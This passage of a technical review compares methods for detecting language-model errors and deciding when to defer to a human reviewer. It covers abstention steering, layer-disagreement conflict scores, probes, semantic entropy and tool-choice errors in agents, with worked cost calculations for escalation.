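These figures come from the reported shares of right, wrong and declined answers. The paper's text gives somewhat higher accuracies on answered questions for Gemma (60.5%) and Qwen (73.1%). GPT-4o would have sent more than half its questions to a person, though it would probably have answered most of them correctly. It would still have been wrong on 31% of the questions it answered, far above the 15% at which deferring was worthwhile in the earlier example of the reject rule.

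The third phase tested whether confidence causally affects abstention. The researchers took 50 questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first to get a steering vector, then added or subtracted it in layers 30 to 40 on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

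Accuracy on answered questions changed much less, from 59.2% with the strongest steering toward low confidence to 53.7% with the strongest steering toward high confidence. Steering can therefore control how often a model defers without making it much better at choosing which questions to defer.

A *mediation analysis* estimates how much of an effect passes through each intermediate step. Steering could move probability from the abstention option to the answers, or it could change how the model turns a given level of confidence into a decision. According to the analysis, the shift in probability accounted for 67.1% of the effect and the change in the decision rule for 26.2%. Controlling for question difficulty made little difference.

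But the first of these steps is nearly the same as the outcome. The model chooses the most probable option, so moving enough probability away from abstention makes it answer. The researchers also built the steering vector from differences in this same gap between answering and abstaining. The result shows that one direction in the activations controls whether the model answers or abstains, but it is weaker evidence that the model first estimates its chance of being right and then acts on that estimate. The second phase is better evidence for that idea, because confidence measured before abstention was an option predicts when the model abstains.

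In the fourth phase, the researchers told models to abstain when their confidence fell below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Higher thresholds led to more abstentions, but the models did not follow them precisely, so an operator can't assume that a model will apply a threshold written into its prompt. Ideally, a model with a calibrated confidence of 80% would be equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was 80%. GPT-4o reached that point at a threshold of 46%, and DeepSeek at 76%. Gemma barely responded to the original instructions, so the researchers had to find a wording that worked.

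The confidence models stated in words also predicted abstention, even after accounting for calibrated confidence. It was worse at separating right from wrong answers, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for calibrated confidence. The models' decisions to abstain thus seem to depend partly on a signal that is only weakly related to whether their answers are right.

### Predicting abstention and predicting errors

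One result in the same paper counts against using internal signals to catch errors. The researchers trained a probe on Gemma's activations just before its answer to predict whether the answer would be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.59 at the best layer, compared with 0.62 for calibrated output confidence. Output confidence had reached 0.81 on the separate calibration questions.

Since the model computes output confidence from its activations, the probe must have missed some of the available information, perhaps because it was trained on only about 2,000 examples. A better probe might exceed 0.62, but this experiment provides no evidence that one would.

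Gemma's activations predicted, with an AUROC of 0.77, whether it would later abstain, even after the researchers accounted for both calibrated and stated confidence. Accounting for the full distribution over the four options lowered this only to 0.75. The researchers don't know what extra information the activations contain, and they found no sign that it helps predict whether the model is right.

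This seems to conflict with the results of Nguyen and colleagues, whose policy clearly beat a measure taken from the output. The difference in method may be one reason, since their policy used the contributions of selected components and the Gemma probe used whole activations. But HaMI also reads whole hidden states, and it spotted unanswerable questions nearly as well as their policy. The baselines also differed, since Nguyen and colleagues compared their policy with a margin between two tokens, while the Gemma probe was compared with calibrated confidence in the chosen answer.

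The most likely reason is that the two studies predict different things. A question is often unanswerable because of something in the prompt, such as a missing document or a date in the future, and the model can detect this without having stored the answer. Whether an answer is right depends on whether the model's stored facts match the world. If Gemma has stored the false claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Dubai, its activations may look much like those for a true fact. The 0.73 that Ferrando and colleagues found for right and wrong answers fits this explanation if many of the errors involved unfamiliar names, which a model can also detect. Researchers could test the explanation by training the same component-based policy to predict errors on SimpleQA and comparing it with the full output distribution.

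The difference matters for any system that receives both kinds of question. Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable and the model would get 160 of the other 800 wrong. At its average error rates, the policy of Nguyen and colleagues would defer about 151 of the unanswerable questions and 102 of the answerable ones. If the policy cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, only about 20 of those 102 would be errors, and the reviewer would never see the other 140 wrong answers.

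## Tests of conflict scores as error detectors

Several studies test whether conflict scores can detect wrong answers, but they often leave out the obvious baseline, the probability the model assigns to its answer. None of the studies compared here includes a calibrated version of that probability, but this is a smaller omission because recalibration usually leaves the AUROC unchanged.

### Disagreement between sampled answers

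Researchers can look for competing answers without examining a model's internals, by asking it the same question several times. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how much the meaning of the answers varies. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes three steps: sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy over the groups. In the version used by *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), two answers belong together if a separate language model gives a probability above 50% that each implies the other. If group c contains n_c of the k samples, then

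semantic entropy = −Σ_c (n_c/k) log(n_c/k)

Suppose a model answers the question about Turkey's capital ten times. Six answers mean Ankara, three mean Istanbul and one is "I don't know". The semantic entropy is 0.90, using natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing.

A model that repeats one wrong answer looks certain because its samples don't disagree. If it gives "Istanbul" a probability of 97%, ten samples will all be "Istanbul" about 74% of the time. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) tested disagreement between runs as an error detector across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.96 for errors that varied from run to run, but only 0.34 to 0.55 for errors that stayed the same. Part of that gap is automatic, because the paper sorted errors into these two groups with a closely related statistic.

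Token probabilities can catch some of the errors that a model repeats across samples. On seven benchmarks, *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that these probabilities often remained informative when the sampled answers agreed. But token probabilities and agreement between samples could both fail when a wrong answer was consistent and had a high probability. An internal conflict score would be most valuable for catching those errors.

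### Counting the layers that agree

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, proposed one of the first such scores. They read the leading answer at every layer with the logit lens and calculated

internal consistency = (earlier layers that agree with the final answer) / (L − 1)

where L is the number of layers. They tested four Llama-2 and Mistral models on true-or-false questions from four datasets, covering reading comprehension, coin flips and logic puzzles. The lens was badly biased. On one set of logic puzzles, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" more than 90% whatever the question. Xie and colleagues corrected this by splitting each layer's readings at their median, as Halawi and colleagues had done.

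When the models wrote out their reasoning first, wrong answers tended to have lower consistency. Xie and colleagues showed this in plots but gave no AUROC. Their main test used the consistency scores to choose between answers. They sampled 40 lines of reasoning per question, added up the scores of the samples that reached each answer, and picked the answer with the highest total. For comparison, they weighted the same samples by the gap in output probability between the top two tokens.

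The two methods performed almost equally. With standard step-by-step reasoning, internal consistency gave accuracies 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points higher than the output gap. With prompts that broke each question into smaller ones, the output gap gave accuracies 0.1 to 0.4 points higher in three of the four models. Learning a separate weight for each layer from 500 labelled examples improved the results for internal consistency, but the output gap had no such training.

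### Votes from layers and tokens

In *Latent Debate*, Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) built a more detailed score by also measuring how strongly each reading favours an answer. They gave models a claim, such as "Generali Group has headquarters in Switzerland", followed by "The statement is True or False:". They then applied the logit lens to the last five or six tokens of the prompt at every layer except the last, and kept only the probabilities of "True" and "False".

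Each reading becomes a vote between −1 (false) and +1 (true). Its size also depends on the token's weight, which is one minus the similarity between the text with and without that token. The simplest conflict score is the variance of the votes:

variance = average of (vote − average vote)²

The full method also lets votes influence one another. Each vote passes to the next token in the same layer, and the last token's vote passes to the next layer. If τ is a vote's initial value and E is the sum of the votes that reach it, its new value is

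σ = tanh(E) + τ(1 − tanh|E|)

For example, a vote of −0.5 that receives +0.1 becomes −0.35. A connection between votes with opposite signs counts as an "attack".

Chen and colleagues calculated five features for the lower, middle and upper thirds of the network: the number of attacks, and the average and variance of the votes before and after this updating. To predict the model's errors, they trained a set of small decision trees on half of each dataset's 500 claims and tested the trees on the other half. Three datasets contained true-or-false claims, and for three others the researchers turned ordinary questions into claims.

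| Score | Average AUROC | Range over six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 0.58 | 0.51–0.68 |
| Average vote | 0.74 | 0.58–0.91 |
| Variance of votes | 0.77 | 0.54–0.91 |
| Variance after updating | 0.71 | 0.50–0.90 |
| SelfCheckGPT (disagreement among ten samples) | 0.59 | 0.45–0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.65 | 0.51–0.77 |
| SAPLMA (ordinary probe) | 0.82 | 0.71–0.90 |
| Full Latent Debate detector | 0.82 | 0.61–0.93 |

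The variance of the votes clearly outperforms semantic entropy, but semantic entropy is a weak baseline when the only answers are "True" and "False". In that case, sampling only estimates a probability that the researchers could have read directly from the model's output. Chen and colleagues did not include that probability as a baseline, in either raw or calibrated form.

Variance is also an imperfect measure of conflict, because it can be higher when all the votes agree than when they are split. If half the votes are +0.3 and half are −0.3, the variance is 0.09. If half are +1 and half are +0.2, it is 0.16, although every vote favours "True". The number of attacks counts opposition directly, but its AUROC is only 0.58. This may understate how well conflict predicts errors, since the count gives two opposing votes near zero as much weight as two strong ones. Still, it is unclear how much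 of the 0.77 AUROC comes from opposition.

The average vote does almost as well, at 0.74, which suggests another explanation. The average mainly shows which answer the layers favour. Suppose a model answers "True" to all 250 true claims in a dataset and to 150 of the 250 false ones. All its errors are then "True" answers, so a score that only recorded the model's answer would have an AUROC of 0.64. The detector could learn such a bias without measuring any conflict. A classifier trained on the output probability of "True" could learn it too, and would have been a better baseline.

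SAPLMA is a small neural network trained on the model's last-layer activations, with no features designed to capture conflict. It matched the full detector on average, doing worse on the three sets of true-or-false claims but better on two of the three sets of converted questions. With only 250 test claims per dataset, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the smaller differences are weak evidence that either method is better. In an appendix, the full detector's average is 0.79 instead of 0.82.

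The detector has a clearer advantage on new data. Trained on one set of claims and tested on the other five datasets, it had an average AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for SAPLMA. This may be because it uses only 15 numbers, while SAPLMA learns from thousands of activations with few examples. A more constrained probe might perform as well as the detector.

### Why a more accurate lens detected fewer errors

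Chen and colleagues then replaced the logit lens with the tuned lens. The error detector got worse, even though the tuned lens gives better readings of the middle layers. The table shows how often the combined votes matched the model's answer and how well the detector found errors.

| Dataset | Match, logit lens | Match, tuned lens | AUROC, logit lens | AUROC, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Claim | 92.4% | 99.8% | 0.84 | 0.59 |
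| CounterFact | 78.2% | 96.4% | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Company | 89.2% | 83.4% | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Average | 86.6% | 93.2% | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that tuning distorts information in the middle layers that is relevant to whether an answer is true. A tuned lens that met its training goal perfectly would show the final answer with the final probability at every layer, so the layers would never disagree. If this explanation is right, the error signal lies in how the middle layers differ from the output. The tuned lens matched the model's answers least often on the Company dataset and detected errors best there, which fits the explanation. The explanation would also mean that the 0.59 on Common Claim is roughly what the output probability could achieve, although a lens can match a model's answers without matching its confidence.

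The result may also have little to do with competing answers. The logit lens often misreads the model's state in the middle layers, but its output is still calculated from that state and could reflect a claim's topic or phrasing. A trained classifier could then learn that the model makes more mistakes on some topics than others. The logit lens would then be a crude probe. Researchers could check this by replacing "True" and "False" with unrelated pairs of words. If the detector worked equally well, its votes would not be measuring support for the two answers.

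The two lenses may have been tested on different models. The paper lists the model as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the logit-lens figures match those it reports for Llama-3.1-8B.

A larger study did not find the same drop. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, used six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters to answer about 6,600 open questions from TriviaQA and 15,600 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. At each layer, a lens provided four kinds of feature:

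- the entropy of the predicted distribution
- the rank of the token the model eventually produced
- whether that token was among the most probable ones
- the negative logarithm of its probability

A random forest, which combines many decision trees, used these features to predict whether the answer was right. With the logit lens, the average AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.80 on MMLU. For the three models with tuned lenses available, the AUROCs with those lenses were 0.001 to 0.028 lower.

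The results may differ partly because Liu and colleagues included the final layer, where entropy and token probability were the most important features. Tuning the earlier layers can't remove that information. But when they trained classifiers on one layer at a time for TriviaQA, neither lens was consistently better, so the tuned lens does not always erase the error signal. The large drop in *Latent Debate* may depend on keeping only the gap between two answers and discarding the rest of each layer's distribution.

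*LLM Microscope* too lacked a baseline of calibrated answer probability. Its main baselines were the models' stated confidence and simple guessing. With the model's answer in the prompt, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.64 on TriviaQA and 0.57 on MMLU. In a comparison that comes closer to testing the output, classifiers that used every layer except the last had higher AUROCs than those that used only the last layer, in all six models. But they also had dozens of times more input values, so this does not show that the extra information was about conflict.

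One of the study's scores, the *parametric knowledge score*, does measure change within the model. It is the distance between the logit lens distributions before and after each MLP. A high score means the MLP changed the prediction a lot, either by overturning the leading candidate or by strengthening it. The score's average AUROC was 0.74 on TriviaQA but 0.54 on MMLU, barely better than guessing.

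### Opposing updates

Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, used the probability of the chosen answer as their main baseline, though without recalibrating it. They did not read candidate answers at all. Instead, they measured whether the MLPs in different layers push the residual stream in consistent directions. Let m_l be what the MLP in layer l adds, s_l the sum of these additions up to layer l, and s_L their sum at the end. Two of their eleven features are

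opposition to the endpoint = max(0, −cos(m_l, s_L))

coherence = |s_l| / (|m_1| + … + |m_l|)

The first is positive when an MLP pushes against the final direction. The second, coherence, falls towards 0 when additions cancel. If one MLP adds a vector of length 3 and the next adds one of length 2 in the opposite direction, coherence is 1/5 = 0.2. Other features measure the size of each addition and how sharply the path turns.

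Eusebi and colleagues tested nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five datasets of 10,000 four-option questions. They combined the features with the answer probability in a logistic regression, using 8,000 questions for training and selection and 2,000 for testing. They compared methods by the *area under the risk–coverage curve* (AURC), which is the average error rate on the answers a model keeps, taken over every level of coverage. Lower values are better. The table shows their results averaged over the nine models and multiplied by 100.

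| Dataset | Answer probability | Path features with probability | Probe on full hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 21.1 | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 13.0 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| HaluDial (dialogue) | 23.3 | 17.1 | 14.4 |
| HaluSum (summaries) | 34.2 | 17.4 | 10.8 |

The path features improved on answer probability in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset. More importantly for deferral, they also helped among answers with similar confidence. When Eusebi and colleagues grouped answers by probability, probability separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance within most groups (AUROCs of about 0.5 to 0.6). The path features did better in nearly all of them. This is good evidence that internal states contain information about errors that is missing from the answer probability.

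However, the path features were used with a classifier trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the answer probability was used without any training. A model might give option A a high probability whenever it gets a question it can't answer. A classifier trained on the probabilities of all four options could learn to distrust those answers without using the internal states. Comparing the two classifiers would show how much of the improvement came from the labels.

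Opposition also explains only some of the results. For Qwen2.5-14B, errors on HaluSum tended to involve a large late addition that broke with the running state, which resembles a late override. Errors on CosmosQA instead involved sideways drift, neither towards the final direction nor against it. In one pair of MMLU answers, both at about 97% confidence, the wrong one, unlike the right one, had pointed in its final direction since the early layers. A search for late reversals would have missed that error. Even when additions oppose each other, they may concern the text's topic or format rather than competing answers.

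The ordinary probe on hidden states had the lowest average AURC on every dataset except MMLU, where it was almost level with the lowest. The path features matched or beat the probe in 10 of the 45 individual combinations and came within two points in another 20. They fell furthest behind on HaluSum, where output probability was least reliable and a good internal signal would help most.

Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, measure disagreement more simply, using only the middle third of the layers. For a candidate piece of text, let H_j be the average hidden state of its tokens at layer j. If the middle layers run from m to n, N is their number and L is the last layer, the two scores are

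disagreement between neighbours = (1/N) Σ (1 − cos(H_j, H_{j+1})), for j from m to n − 1

disagreement with the last layer = (1/N) Σ (1 − cos(H_j, H_L)), for j from m to n

The method uses these scores to choose what a model writes. When several next tokens are plausible, it continues each one for a short span and picks the span with the highest value of log p − α × disagreement, where p is the span's probability and α sets the strength of the penalty. A variant increases the penalty for less probable spans. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the variant raised Llama-3.1-8B's combined score for truthful and informative answers by 12.4 points over ordinary decoding and 1.6 points over the best competing method.

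That result suggests that disagreement can help select text, but it does not show how well the score would flag errors. Subbalakshmi and colleagues did test whether their scores differed between true and false text, and found p-values below 10⁻¹³. A p-value can be small because the difference is large or because there are many examples, so it can't be converted into an AUROC. They also did not compare their scores with answer probability as detectors. A change in a hidden state's direction may also be routine, since every useful layer transforms its input.

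### Detecting a clash between prompt and memory

Some probes look for conflict directly. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, first recorded what models answered from memory. They then asked the same questions with a passage that either supported or contradicted that answer, and trained a logistic regression at each layer to tell the two cases apart:

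P(conflict) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Here h is the activation at the last token of the prompt and w is the learned weight vector. In Llama-3-8B, the probe's accuracy was no better than chance in the early layers, started to rise around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% at layer 14. Another probe predicted whether the model would follow the passage or its memory, and that probe's accuracy levelled off around layer 16. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model detects the conflict before it selects a source.

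A clash can occur without an error, though. If the passage is more up to date than the model's memory, as in the World Cup example, and the model follows it, a reviewer has nothing to correct. Zhao and colleagues did not use their probe to predict errors or compare it with output confidence. The contradicting passages in NQSwap, one of their datasets, are edited versions of real ones, so the probe might partly detect signs of editing.

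The probe's accuracy would also be less useful in practice, because real clashes may be rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts contain a clash, and the probe is right 90% of the time both on those prompts and on the rest. It would correctly flag 45 prompts and wrongly flag 95. A system could still use the probe to show a reviewer why a case needs attention, or to trigger a check of which source is newer.

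### Asking the question twice

A system without access to a model's internals can still look for unstable answers. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, ask each multiple-choice question twice, adding "I don't know" at a random position among the options the second time. If R₁ and R₂ are the two answers, the rule is

keep R₁ if R₁ = R₂; otherwise abstain

One test used four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and 100 questions from each of four datasets. Without abstention, the models answered 40.3% of questions incorrectly. With the abstention rule, they answered 20.1% incorrectly, but they also withheld correct answers to about 9.3% of questions. The rule deferred about 29 of every 100 questions, and roughly two thirds of the withheld answers were wrong. These results correspond to an AUROC of about 0.67 for a yes-or-no signal.

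One baseline did use the output distribution, abstaining when its entropy was more than one standard deviation above the dataset's average. It deferred only about 13% of questions, so its error rate is not directly comparable with that of *Second Guess*. If entropy is normally distributed for both right and wrong answers, with equal spread, lowering the threshold until the baseline withheld as many right answers as *Second Guess* did would catch about 34% of errors, compared with 50% for *Second Guess*. Part of this advantage may come from *Second Guess* deferring more often on the harder datasets, whereas the entropy rule had a separate threshold for each dataset.

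The extra option usually exposed errors by making the model switch to another answer, and the model rarely chose "I don't know" itself. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, 21 of Qwen's wrong answers changed to another option and only 2 changed to "I don't know". The switches may reveal two closely matched candidates, since a small change in the prompt could put the second one ahead. But adding an option also moves some of the others and changes their letters, so the switches may partly reflect sensitivity to order. Asking twice with the original options in a different order would show whether "I don't know" is needed.

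The method held up better than entropy after fine-tuning. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal fine-tuned two of the models, which made their outputs more confident and their entropy less informative. *Second Guess* still lowered the combined share of wrong answers given and right answers withheld by 8 percentage points, compared with at most about 2.5 for the entropy rule. Instability can therefore help detect some errors that models make confidently.

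Under the assumptions used earlier (an error costs 10, a review costs 1 and the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time), it would still be better to send every question to the reviewer than to use the rule. About 28.5% of the answers the rule keeps are wrong, and deferring lowers the expected cost whenever the error rate is above 15%. The rule would cost about 245 per 100 questions, compared with 150 for sending everything to the reviewer. Its gains were also largest for the weakest models, and Qwen did not improve on CommonsenseQA, where it was already right about 85% of the time.

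### Conflict scores and ordinary probes

The studies use different measures, so only comparisons within a row of this table are meaningful.

| Study and measure | Conflict score | Ordinary probe | Output measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, AUROC | 0.77 (variance of votes) | 0.82 | 0.65 (semantic entropy) |
| Liu and colleagues, AUROC on TriviaQA | 0.74 (change made by MLPs) | 0.68 | 0.64 (stated confidence) |
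| Liu and colleagues, AUROC on MMLU | 0.54 (change made by MLPs) | 0.70 | 0.57 (stated confidence) |
| Eusebi and colleagues, AURC × 100 (lower is better) | 13.0 (path features with answer probability) | 11.1 | 19.0 (answer probability) |
| Xie and colleagues, accuracy of weighted answers | 75.3% (agreement between layers) | not tested | 75.0% (gap between top two tokens) |

Conflict scores did much better than semantic entropy and, on TriviaQA, much better than stated confidence. On MMLU, the conflict score did slightly worse than stated confidence. Conflict scores have only a very small advantage over the gap between the top two tokens. Eusebi and colleagues found the conflict score's largest gain over answer probability, but an ordinary probe gained more. A conflict score clearly beats the probe only in the TriviaQA row, and that probe was probably weak. It applied a random forest to the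 raw activations of one token, while the conflict score used every layer, and random forests are poor at combining thousands of small signals into a single direction.

The internal states contain information about errors, and measures of disagreement recover part of it. A probe trained to recognise errors usually recovers at least as much, so on this evidence conflict itself does not seem to be the main source of the signal. Conflict scores may still be preferable when labelled examples are scarce or the questions change, as the transfer results in *Latent Debate* suggest. However, they aren't the only method that can work with few labels. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) used 50 examples with right and wrong answers to find a single direction in the activations, without training a classifier. This direction separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, well above that of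 the probability the model gave each answer.

An ordinary probe does not reliably beat output-based scores either. In the earlier experiment with Gemma on SimpleQA, the probe scored 0.59, just below calibrated confidence at 0.62. The component-based policy of Nguyen and colleagues did better than its output baseline, but it predicted whether a question was answerable, not whether an answer was correct. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. It found that access to a model's internals raised the best achievable performance but did not guarantee consistent gains.

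Any of these scores could be measuring how hard a question is, which a system might judge from the text alone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this with a model that reuses its layers several times. Before the model stated an answer, a probe on its hidden states predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the answer would be right. A simple word-count classifier that read the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response reached 0.641, and a fine-tuned language model reading the visible text predicted about as well as the hidden states. The hidden states still helped distinguish between two answers to the same question, where difficulty is equal. Conflict scores need the same control, because a score that only identifies hard questions could be replaced by a model that reads the questions and needs less compute.

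## Evidence from tool-using agents and deployed models

An *agent* is a model that can use tools, such as a web search, a database query or a command that sends an email. The model writes the tool's name and its arguments, and a program then runs the tool. A wrong choice of tool or arguments can do damage before anyone reads the output.

The more damage an error would do, the lower the chance of error at which deferring becomes worthwhile. With the losses used earlier (10 for an error and 1 for a review) and a reviewer who errs 5% of the time, deferring was worthwhile when the chance of an error was above 15%. If an action cannot be undone and the loss from an error is 100, the threshold falls to 0.05 + 1/100 = 6%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A system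 could apply a lower threshold to those few calls and a higher one to the rest.

### Habitual tool choices

Models favour certain tools much as they favour memorised answers to factual questions. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 300 requests without a list of tools and sampled ten calls for each request. On average, 61% to 78% of the calls for a request named the same tool, depending on the model.

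They then repeated the requests with a list of tools. In one version, the list included the model's habitual choice. In the other, they replaced it with an equivalent tool that had a different name and a reworded description, so a correct choice was always available. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B chose a wrong or non-existent tool, with the requests sorted into fifths by the strength of its habit.

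| Tool list | Weakest habit | Second fifth | Third fifth | Fourth fifth | Strongest habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the habit | 5.0% | 6.2% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| Clashes with the habit | 18.3% | 35.0% | 52.4% | 67.8% | 79.0% |

A strong habit did no harm when the list matched it, but when the two conflicted, the model made errors on nearly four in five requests. The other five models showed the same pattern.

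Ordinary software could catch some of these errors. A model may keep calling a renamed tool by its old name, and a program can reject any call to a tool that isn't on the list. Qi and colleagues do not report how many errors were of this kind. They also renamed arguments, and a simple check would catch every argument-naming error they counted, because they defined such an error as a name the tool does not accept.

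A wrong value in a valid argument, such as the wrong date, is harder to catch, and a clash with the model's habits predicts these errors less well. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error rate rose only from 8% in the fifth of cases with the weakest clash to 16% in the fifth with the strongest. A conflict score would therefore be most useful for detecting calls to a real but unsuitable tool.

### Detecting the clash

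Qi and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe at each layer to tell matching tool lists from clashing ones, using the activations at the last token of the input. The best layer's probe was right 87.2% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 85.6% in Qwen-3.5-9B. Accuracy fell to about 53% when they removed the tool list from the input, so the probe was not just recognising certain requests.

The probe could still have been reacting to unfamiliar names. To test this, the researchers added a control that renamed tools without creating a clash. If a model's habitual choice is `fetch_weather_info`, for example, the clashing list contains `geo_obs_historical` and the control contains `retrieve_weather_data`. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's average score was 0.24 for matching lists, 0.41 for the control and 0.81 for clashing lists. Novelty explains some of this increase, but not most of it. But `geo_obs_historical`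 is also a less clear name for a weather tool, so the probe may partly detect how hard it is to tell what a tool does.

The score also predicted errors among clashing inputs. From the lowest fifth of scores to the highest, the error rate rose from 19.6% to 81.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 17.8% to 79.4% in Qwen-3.5-9B. The reported AUROCs, 0.84 and 0.81, look too high for these rates. If Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rises evenly across the five groups, its AUROC should be about 0.75, and it cannot exceed 0.83 even if the score ranks the cases within each group perfectly. Llama-3.1-70B has a reported AUROC of 0.88, but its error rates, 11.8% in the lowest group and 63.2% in the highest, allow at most about 0.85. Either the AUROCs or the error rates are wrong, or they come from different sets of inputs.

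Reading the model's internals may not be necessary to get this information. Sorting requests by habit strength, which requires only sampled outputs, separated them into groups with error rates of 18% and 79%, almost the same range as the probe. A system could sample a few calls without the tool list and check whether the model's favourite tool is missing from the list. That would take several extra generations per request, while the probe adds almost no computation. Qi and colleagues did not compare either measure with the probability the model assigns to its chosen tool, so their results do not show that a conflict score would improve on output confidence.

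In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B, even the lowest-scoring fifth of clashing inputs has an error rate above 15%. At the costs used earlier, a reviewer should therefore see every clashing call, and the score would only need to separate clashing lists from matching ones, where errors are about 5%. The ranking within clashing inputs matters more in the larger Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3.5-27B, where the lowest-scoring fifth has error rates of about 12% and 10%, so those calls could go ahead without review.

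### Redirecting attention or calling a human

Qi and colleagues use their probe to correct the model rather than to call a human. Their method, EscapeGuard, acts only when the probe's score P is above 0.6. It then adds a bonus to the attention scores of the tokens that name and describe the available tools:

bonus = 1.8 × (P − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6)

A score of 0.8 gives a bonus of 0.9, which multiplies those tokens' weight relative to the rest of the text by e^0.9, or about 2.5. Once the model has picked a tool, the method does the same for the description of that tool's arguments.

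Across six benchmarks, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average rate of wrong tool choices from 21% to 11%. On a separate test with renamed tools, the rate fell from 50.4% to 8.6%. On four of the benchmarks, though, using the probe to detect conflict and decide when to act accounted for only about a quarter of the improvement. The average error rate there for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B was 19.1% without the method, 11.2% when it boosted attention on every request, and 8.3% when it did so only above the threshold.

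The same threshold could be used to send calls to a reviewer instead of redirecting attention. The score exceeds it on roughly 35–45% of requests. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B makes 1,000 calls, 212 of them wrong, and the score flags 400. Suppose also that each error costs 10 and each review costs 1.5. Redirecting attention leaves about 110 errors, which cost 1,100. Reviewing the 400 flagged calls would cost 600, plus 10 for each error among the other 600 calls. EscapeGuard does not alter those 600 calls, so their errors must be among the 110 that remain. Escalation would therefore cost between 600 and 1,700, and it is cheaper only if the unflagged calls contain fewer than 50 errors. Qi and colleagues do not report how many they contain.

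The interruptions would also add up over a long task. The benchmarks used single requests, but an agent may make dozens of calls before it finishes. If the score flagged each call independently 40% of the time, a ten-call task would finish without interruption only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). Flags would probably cluster within tasks, which would raise that figure, but few users would accept anything close to it.

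Only escalation can handle some cases. The tests always included a correct tool, so more attention to the list could lead the model to it. If the list has no suitable tool, or a tool's description is wrong, more attention will not help and could make a bad choice more likely. A person could notice the problem and add a tool or stop the task.

Training a model to hesitate does not fully solve the problem either. Relign, a method that does this, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's error rate from 22.8% to 14.6% with the original tools but raised it from 50.4% to 55.2% with renamed tools.

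### Confidence over a whole task

An agent can also choose valid tools throughout and still fail. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tried to predict whether three coding models with 7 to 14 billion parameters would complete tasks of up to ten turns. The models ran shell commands, queried databases or wrote Python functions, and programs checked the results. Success rates ranged from 22.5% to 71.3%.

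They compared two scores based on internal states with two based on output probabilities:

- *Token confidence* is the average probability of the tokens the agent wrote, which a logistic regression converts to a chance of success.
- *Holistic trajectory calibration* uses 48 features of how those probabilities change during the task.
- *Latent trajectory dynamics* uses 28 features of how the residual stream moves from one point in the task to the next.
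- The *action representation probe* averages the last layer's states at the end of each action, reduces the average to 64 numbers and applies a logistic regression.

Of the four, latent trajectory dynamics comes closest to measuring conflict. One of its features is

path efficiency = |h_T − h₁| / Σ |h_{t+1} − h_t|

where h_t is the last layer's state at turn t and T is the final turn. An agent whose state moves steadily in one direction has an efficiency near 1, while one that moves back and forth has an efficiency near 0. Switching between two approaches might lower it, but so might a useful sequence of different steps. The table gives AUROCs for predicting success, averaged over the three models.

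| Score | Shell commands | Database queries | Python functions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Holistic trajectory calibration | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Latent trajectory dynamics | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Action representation probe | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Mammen and colleagues conclude that both internal methods consistently outperform the output-based ones. Their results support this for the probe, which beat the best output score in eight of nine combinations of model and task. Latent trajectory dynamics did so in only five, and its average was the same as that of holistic trajectory calibration. As in the single-question tests, an ordinary probe recovered more information about errors than a score based on how the internal state moves.

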